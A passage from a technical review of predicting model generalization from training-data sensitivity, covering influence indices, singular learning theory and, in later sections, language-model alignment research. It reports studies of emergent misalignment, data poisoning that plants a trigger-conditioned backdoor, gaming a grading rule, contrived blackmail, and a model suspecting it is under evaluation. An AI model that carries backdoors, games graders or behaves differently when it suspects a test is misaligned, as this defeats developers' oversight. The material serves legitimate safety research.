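| Group DRO | Higher | 80.7% | 60.2% | 20.5 |

The index flagged group DRO, which was the worst method on the new collection. Ye and colleagues count this as a success, but group DRO was also worst on the familiar collections, so ordinary held-out accuracy would have given the same ranking. All three methods lost between 20 and 21 points, whatever their index, so on this dataset the index predicted neither the size of the drop nor which method would drop the most.

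The calculation also requires someone to divide the training data into domains, and the inverse Hessian occasionally became unstable when an eigenvalue was close to zero. Restricting the calculation to the final part of the network made it up to 2,000 times faster and avoided most of the problems with large Hessians, but it ignored how the features themselves would respond.

### Rival predictors

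Forecasts based on sensitivity to training data have to be compared with simpler ones, the simplest of which uses accuracy on data like the training data. In 2021, Miller and colleagues described a pattern they called "accuracy on the line", in which many models' accuracies on familiar and shifted data often fall close to a straight line after suitable rescaling. Once the line has been fitted to a few models, it can be used to forecast any other model's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data, but fitting it requires labeled data from the new distribution.

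Baek and colleagues removed that requirement in 2022 with a method called agreement-on-the-line. They found that when accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree lie on nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. Ignoring the rescaling, suppose one pair agrees on 90% of familiar inputs and 80% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 65%. The line through these points predicts that a model with 86% accuracy on familiar data will have 74% accuracy on the new data.

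Both methods work only if the line exists. In Liu and colleagues' tabular data, the fit ranged from an $R^2$ of 0.841 for one shift to 0.038 for another, and it failed where the relation between inputs and outputs changed. Agreement between models cannot reveal that kind of change if the inputs stay the same, because the models' answers stay the same too. The failure is even worse on Colored MNIST, where Ye and colleagues found that ordinary training beat a more robust method on every held-out training domain but did worse in the worst domain.

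Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, study the vectors that an image classifier produces just before its final layer. The vectors for each class form a cloud. One of their measures is the cloud's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions of variation that matter for separating classes. Another is the cloud's utility, which falls when the network compresses the cloud wastefully. They propose that low values of these measures mean a network has specialized too narrowly in its training task.

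Chou and colleagues trained networks of five designs on CIFAR-10, then froze the features and fitted a new final layer to recognize 100 other kinds of object. According to their conference poster, correlations between effective dimension and accuracy on the new task ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, while those for accuracy on the original task ranged from 0.12 to 0.76.

They then took pairs of publicly available networks with the same design but different training, and used the two measures to predict which network in each pair would do better on nine new datasets. The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the network with the higher original accuracy was right only 37% of the time. That baseline is weak, because always choosing the older network, which had the lower original accuracy in every pair, would have been right about 63% of the time.

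Chou and colleagues also report that the method fails on corrupted versions of the original images with the same classes. On these images, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor and the geometric pattern did not hold. The best indicator therefore depends on the kind of shift, which a developer may not know in advance.

*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits, the pathways of interaction between a network's internal components, to predict performance on shifted data. One of its measures is for comparing models before deployment, and the other is for monitoring a deployed model as its inputs change. On average, the two measures correlated with performance better than existing predictors did, by 13.4% and 34.1% respectively.

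The supplement to *Inside-Out* gives results for training on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and testing on another, which is a shift outside the support of the training distribution. The table compares two predictors with one version of the circuit measure. Sharpness measures how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from the trained solution.

| $R^2$ with accuracy on the new style | Original accuracy | Sharpness | Circuit measure |
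|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to cartoons | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Photographs to sketches | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Art to photographs | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

The circuit measure beat original accuracy on 11 of the 12 pairs, though often by a small margin. The networks ranged from those with no pretraining, which averaged 20% on new styles, to those pretrained on huge collections, which averaged nearly 70%. Any indicator that tracks pretraining quality will look accurate on such a varied group, but choosing between two similar models is harder.

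Sharpness was a very poor predictor. Like a susceptibility, it describes the loss around a trained solution, so its failure is a reason not to assume that such local measurements will predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Susceptibilities may do better because they concern a particular behavior and particular data, but neither comparison included them or influence functions.

### Language models

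OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested whether changes to a language model's training data affect its behavior in situations unlike the training text. The changes were made in midtraining, a stage between the initial training on general text and the later training on specific skills. The researchers made three versions of a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AI systems behave well. Another trained on the same number of documents in which the systems misbehave, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training, which could have hidden the effect.

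The difference between the versions shrank as the tests moved away from the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios, the versions came out in the expected order. The gap was smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents.
- On chat tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations, the two versions with extra documents mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the version without them.
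- On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems that can only be passed by cheating, the average scores of all three were not significantly different.

The chat results are a problem for any forecast that assumes an effect on nearby tests will carry over to distant ones. Training on documents about misbehaving AI made the model behave worse than the baseline on similar questions, but as well or better in chat. On one benchmark about concern for human well-being, the model trained on these documents scored better than the one trained on documents about good behavior. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may make alignment a more prominent subject for the model, so that it learns good behavior faster later. If so, the topic of the documents mattered more than the actions they described.

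This test covered one dataset at one stage of training, and OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may be too few. The test also compared finished models without calculating any derivative. A derivative of the chat scores themselves might have had the right sign. The result rules out the shortcut of measuring sensitivity on convenient questions and assuming that distant behavior will move the same way.

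Other data can have broader effects. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training on cases that resembled a particular test improved results on that test but not on separate alignment audits. However, training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though advising is a different task from acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

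How similar training data and a test look does not reliably determine how strongly the data affects the test result. This is a reason to measure sensitivity, since a covariance or an influence could in principle show that training on advice to others affects the model's own conduct. It is also a reason to measure sensitivity on several different kinds of test.

Even varied tests can all differ from deployment in the same way. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its scores in those cases may not predict its behavior in real use.

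Reweighting the test set is a poor remedy. Of 1,000 such cases, only 40 would show no sign that the model suspects a test. Counting only those 40 would leave a small sample, and they may be unusual in other ways, such as being too simple to raise suspicion. A model may also suspect a test without writing that it does. Every case could then share the property that separates testing from deployment, and no set of weights would remove it.

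### Which parts of the forecast researchers have tested

A forecast from training sensitivity combines several claims, and the evidence for some of them is much stronger than for others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The slope predicts what retraining on slightly reweighted data would do | Tested many times. Good for convex models, mixed for deep networks, and better for rankings than for sizes |
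| Observed shifts predict the typical size of unobserved ones | Supported on gene-expression data, with indirect support from census incomes |
| Uneven influence across training domains predicts accuracy in a new domain | Strong on Colored MNIST. No gain over held-out accuracy on VLCS |
| Susceptibilities predict how a fixed model behaves on shifted data | Not tested by the percolation and reward-model experiments, which retrained the model instead |
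| Sensitivity to training data predicts a language model's misbehavior in deployment | Not tested by the OpenAI and Anthropic studies, which compared models after training |

To test the last two claims directly, researchers would start with many models that have similar accuracy on familiar data. They would measure each model's sensitivity, record a forecast, and only then collect results from a later year or another institution. The forecast would have to beat held-out accuracy, which takes almost no effort to measure and already did as well as the influence index on real photographs.

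## When a small change in the data switches the learned solution

Several sets of parameters can fit the same training data and still give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. A slight reweighting of the data may switch training from one of these solutions to another. Singular learning theory, the mathematics behind susceptibilities, weighs each solution's loss against its complexity to estimate when such a switch should happen.

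### The odds between two solutions

The measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Take all the parameter settings near a solution whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's own loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be their volume. As Wang and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning*, the LLC is the number of times this volume halves when $\epsilon$ halves:

$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}.$$

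With one parameter and a loss of $\theta^2$, the parameter values whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum lie between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ divides the length of this interval by $2^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The flatter loss $\theta^4$ has $\lambda = 1/4$. A model with $d$ parameters and an invertible Hessian at the minimum has $\lambda = d/2$, and flat directions make $\lambda$ smaller than $d/2$. Replacing $\theta$ with $a+b$ in the first example leaves $\lambda$ at $1/2$, even though the model now has two parameters.

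When the number of training examples $n$ is large, the posterior probability of the region around a solution with loss $L$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. The log odds of solution A against solution B are therefore

$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B-\lambda_A)\log n.$$

If both solutions fit the data equally well, the posterior favors the one with the lower LLC. But the loss difference is multiplied by $n$ and the LLC difference only by $\log n$, so a very small difference in loss can outweigh a large difference in LLC.

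Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and the simpler solution's LLC is lower by 2. This adds $2\log 10{,}000 = 18.4$ to the log odds in its favor, which corresponds to odds of a hundred million to one. A loss difference of only $18.4/10{,}000$, about 0.0018 per example, cancels that advantage. Now suppose the two solutions have the same loss on nearly all the examples, but the simpler one's loss is higher by 1 on each example of a rare kind.

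| Rare examples among 10,000 | Simpler solution's extra average loss | Probability of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.02% |
| 15 | 0.0015 | 3% |
| 18 | 0.0018 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.0020 | 83% |
| 25 | 0.0025 | 99.9% |

Going from 15 rare examples to 20 reverses the preference, although the KL divergence of the change is below 0.0001. Two random samples from the same source could easily differ by that much. The exact threshold is uncertain because the formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$. An omitted term of 3 would move the threshold by three rare examples.

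### What a derivative misses, and what a comparison can find

With 15 rare examples, a sampler that starts at the simpler solution stays there, just as the simulated magnet stayed in one of its two states. The local susceptibilities it produces do not show that another region is about to become more probable.

A derivative that covered both regions would not help much either. With 10 rare examples, each additional one raises the complex solution's probability by about 0.02 percentage points. Extending that slope to 25 rare examples gives a probability of 0.35%, but the true probability is 99.9%.

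A developer can make a better prediction by comparing the two solutions, but must first find the second one. As long as each solution barely moves, its average loss is linear in the data weights, so the developer can measure both losses on every kind of example and calculate the first term of the log odds for any reweighting. The second term requires estimating how the data weights change each solution's LLC, which susceptibilities can do. This method extrapolates the log odds, which change steadily in the table, instead of the probability, which jumps.

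### Two rules for balancing parentheses

Wang and Murfet tested this kind of comparison on a task with two known solutions. The task comes from Li and colleagues, who in 2025 trained small transformers to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested, as "(())" is. A network can solve the training task with either of two rules. The Nested rule checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens and that all of them close by the end. The Equal-Count rule checks only that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal.

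The two rules classify sequences such as "))((" differently, because these have equal counts but are not nested. Li and colleagues left all such sequences out of the training data and used them as the test. A network that has learned Nested rejects them and scores near 1, while one that has learned Equal-Count accepts them and scores near 0. Both rules classify the training data perfectly, so reweighting those data cannot give either rule a lower loss and can only act through the LLCs.

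Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibility of 30 of the trained networks to each of 1,024 training sequences. To represent the two rules, they averaged the results separately over the three networks with the highest test accuracy (about 0.91) and the three with the lowest (0.111 or less). The difference between the two averages is the susceptibility gap. A sequence with a large gap should raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. Under simplifying assumptions, the pseudo-inverse formula for patterning gives weights proportional to this gap.

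Two kinds of incorrectly nested sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. According to the susceptibilities, giving these sequences more weight should raise the LLC of Nested and so favor Equal-Count. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra parentheses of one type, and in at least half of the positions where the running counts of opening and closing parentheses differ, the closing count is higher. Giving these more weight should raise the LLC of Equal-Count and so favor Nested.

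The original training set had 100,000 correct sequences and 100,000 incorrect ones. For the first new dataset, Wang and Murfet removed 36,600 incorrect sequences at random and added two copies of each of 18,300 newly generated almost-nested sequences. For the second, they removed 67,100 and added four copies of each of 19,000 almost-equal sequences. They trained 100 networks on each of the three datasets, using ten random seeds and ten orderings of the data.

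| Training data | Intended change | Measured change in LLC | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested sequences | Raise Nested's LLC | Nested's rose, Equal-Count's barely changed | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal sequences | Raise Equal-Count's LLC | Both fell, Nested's by much more | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained on the first new dataset learned Equal-Count, even though the change involved only examples on which the rules agree. The second dataset also shifted the networks in the intended direction, but it did so by making Nested even easier. Equal-Count's LLC, which was supposed to rise, fell. Wang and Murfet say this mismatch may reflect the limits of linear response, since their changes to the data were finite rather than infinitesimal.

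The two changes to the data were large. About 0.5% of random sequences are almost nested and 3.7% are almost equal. If the original incorrect sequences had similar proportions of each, the changes have KL divergences of roughly 0.6 and 0.8, which are larger than the divergence from growing a group from 10% to 50% of the data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that comparing two solutions can identify which examples favor each, but it doesn't show that a tiny reweighting can cause a switch.

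The results also do not fit the posterior odds closely. With 200,000 examples, an LLC difference of 1 would favor the simpler rule by 200,000 to 1, yet networks trained on the original data learned both rules. For the posterior to give odds of about 70 to 30, the LLCs would have to differ by only about 0.07. More likely, gradient descent does not follow the posterior exactly. Wang and Murfet offer the experiment as evidence only that changes that favor a solution under the posterior also favor it in training.

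### Suppressing and strengthening an induction circuit

In the same paper, Wang and Murfet tested patterning on the 3-million-parameter language model whose induction circuit appeared in the second component of the response matrix. They multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with that component by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. At zero weight, the circuit almost completely failed to form. At higher weights it formed earlier and was stronger, and models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, while ordinary models had one or two.

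Removing the tokens cut the model's susceptibility to repeated sequences about tenfold, but doubling or quadrupling their weight raised the final susceptibility only slightly. A linear approximation around the ordinary model cannot describe both effects. Collecting the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once, although Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models.

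### Emergent misalignment

In language models, the competing solutions are harder to identify. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The model then gave misaligned answers to questions on many subjects unrelated to programming. The fine-tuning data are consistent with both a narrow solution (write insecure code) and a general one (behave badly), and training produced something closer to the general one.

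*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* supports this description. It finds that models can learn the narrow behavior alone, but the general solution is measurably more stable and efficient. This resembles the preference for a low LLC, though neither stability nor efficiency is the same measurement as the LLC. The paper also reports that experts, in a survey registered before the results were known, failed to predict emergent misalignment.

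Other evidence fits this account less well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to steer training on one narrow fine-tuning task toward alternative solutions. They found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The narrow solution may exist but be hard to reach by ordinary training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the broad generalization as contested, because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different data and models. It also notes that misalignment scores for the same answers change substantially with the judge and the threshold.

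The outcome depends on the starting model as well as the data. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of a language model on the same insecure code. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed sign repeatedly during pretraining. A sensitivity measured at one checkpoint could therefore have the wrong sign for the next.

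### The share of bad data and what surrounds it

Diluting bad data with good data can reduce emergent misalignment less than one would expect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), mixing ordinary chat data into misaligned financial, medical and sports data slightly reduced misalignment in some cases but did not eliminate it. The subject of the bad data mattered far more than whether other data was mixed in.

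*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restores its alignment. But later work by Dubiński and colleagues found that such remedies can leave conditional misalignment, which reappears when a prompt contains cues from the original training data, so a test on ordinary prompts would miss it.

Training examples that look harmless can also change a model's behavior broadly. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes emergent misalignment as one case of a broader phenomenon, in which training on a very narrow set of examples changes a model's general behavior. In one experiment, a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on 208 obsolete bird names from an 1838 book adopted a broad 19th-century persona. Filtering out suspicious examples might not prevent this, since an old bird name is harmless.

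*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a search for such datasets. The researchers had a language model propose and revise fine-tuning data meant to produce a target behavior while appearing to be about something else. They told the model not to justify its changes with a theory, because it "probably can't" correctly explain why a dataset has its effect.

The effects of removing data can be just as hard to predict. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies traits that Google's Gemini acquired from supervised fine-tuning, such as confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. A teacher model wrote the training replies. For some small sets of prompts, the trait remained when the prompts were dropped but disappeared when a different teacher answered them.

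Dropping a prompt is a reweighting because it sets the example's weight to zero, but replacing its reply adds a new example. The different results may be due to redundancy, as with the duplicated photograph, where either copy alone was enough. Or the new replies may teach the opposite behavior, which downweighting cannot do. In either case, someone who audits the data by setting the suspect examples' weights to zero could wrongly conclude that those examples did not contribute to the trait.

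### Clean data that strengthen poisoned data

Poisoned examples are training examples designed to give a model an unwanted behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean examples can make poisoned ones more effective. This is the clearest evidence against adding up the effects of separate examples.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model responded in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and still answered everyone else in English.

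Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced it at most 4.0% of the time. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German was 0% when all the lists were clean, 0% when all were poisoned, and 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. A formula that gives each example a fixed contribution would interpolate linearly between the all-clean and all-poisoned rates, and so predict 0% for every mixture. A product term, like those Mao and Du used for pairs of text sources, could capture the rise and fall, but fitting it would require results from training on mixtures.

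The effect is not limited to hidden signals in lists of numbers.

| Poisoned data | Behavior measured | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | German answers to Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Archaic bird names, requested by Michael | 19th-century persona with Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading rule, with a prompt requesting this | Misaligned answers under that prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
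| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labeled 7 | Other digits with the patch classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row concerns inoculation prompting, a safety technique. Developers request the bad behavior during training so that the model associates it with the request and does not show it otherwise. With 20% of the examples poisoned, misalignment stayed low under a normal prompt (4.5%) but more than doubled under the inoculation prompt. The researchers report each run's highest rate, so these figures somewhat overstate the effect.

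Clarke and colleagues explain the results with a regression in which a behavior can attach either to the task (continuing a list) or to the trigger (the name Michael). The poisoned examples always contain both. Because the task is the larger feature, a penalty on large coefficients favors attaching the behavior to the task, which does not appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the task without the behavior, so the regression attributes the behavior to the trigger instead. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the fraction of the behavior that appears in conversation with the trigger is

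$$\frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $a$ and $c$ describe the penalty and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one.

For 5,000 poisoned examples and a perfect match, the illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ give a fraction of 0.03 with no clean data, 0.37 with 1,000 clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. In this model the derivative at the poisoned dataset has the right sign, so an influence function could show that clean examples strengthen the trigger. Extrapolating linearly from that derivative gives 0.64 for 1,000 clean examples, which is too high but usable as a warning, and 61 for 100,000, which is impossible for a fraction. An audit that tests the poisoned examples on their own also fails, because it measures only the 0.03.

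The experiments broadly support the explanation. Removing the names from the prompts eliminated the German answers in all nine settings Clarke and colleagues tried. Clean data had the largest effect when they closely resembled the poisoned data. In the misalignment experiment, replacing these similar clean data with general instructions lowered the misalignment rate from 15.7% to 9.7%. Replacing them with mathematics problems lowered it to 6.0%, no higher than with the poisoned data alone.

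The regression does not explain every result. Gemma-3-4b-it, a second model, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. When the researchers trained Gemma with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive optimizer, it never learned the German response. Neither the regression nor the posterior odds include the optimizer, so a forecast based on either would have been wrong here. The language-model experiments also used small models and artificial datasets, and did not test pretraining.

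### Warning signs

Some researchers argue that measurements taken before fine-tuning can reveal these changes in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's internal activations. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more misaligned on closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.731 between distance and misalignment across 12 settings. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores for individual questions.

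These are fairly strong forecasts from an untrained starting point, but they mostly concern where misalignment will appear once a dataset is known to cause it. The distance depends only on the prompts, so it would be the same if the training replies contained secure code. Measuring it also could not have revealed the effect of the clean number lists on conversations with Michael, which arose from a contrast between two sets of examples.

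A second sign is how well the model has learned the narrow behavior. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares the rate of an undesirable persona inside the training domain with its rate outside. When both rates are converted to standard deviations on a normal curve, they lie close to a straight line across models and training settings ($R^2 = 0.97$). Training only the bottom three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training only the top three gave 0.37. Suppose the rate outside the domain is 2.3% when the rate inside is 50%. If the inside rate rises to 84%, the outside rate rises to 8.5% with the first slope and 5.2% with the second.

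This relationship is gradual, so a developer could use mild cases to predict more severe ones, but only once the persona has begun to spread. The line describes how thoroughly a model learns its data, so it doesn't cover changes in the data's composition, which can have abrupt effects. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* found sudden changes as the mixing ratio or model size varied.

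Even an abrupt change may follow a predictable curve. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put harmless biographical facts about Hitler into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The transition closely followed an S-shaped curve from a model of how evidence changes beliefs. On this curve the log odds change steadily, as do the log odds between two solutions in the posterior. The experiment involved no retraining, so it is only an analogy for changes in training data.

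If the analogy holds, developers could look for a switch by retraining a model many times and counting how often each solution appears. In the rare-example case, the complex solution has a probability of 3% with 15 rare examples and 8% with 16. A straight line through the log odds at those two points correctly places the switch between 18 and 19. But with only 10 rare examples, the complex solution would appear about once in 4,500 runs, so nobody would foresee the switch.

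Variation between random seeds is a sign that takes less computation to check. On the original data, before any reweighting, some of the parentheses networks learned one rule and some learned another, and retraining a handful of them would probably have revealed this. *Sometimes I am a Tree* reports similar inconsistency between seeds in language models that learn to turn statements into questions, where the mix of training sentences influences which grammatical rule a model applies to unfamiliar sentences. Agreement between seeds is less informative than disagreement, because all 100 networks trained on the extra almost-nested sequences learned the same wrong rule.
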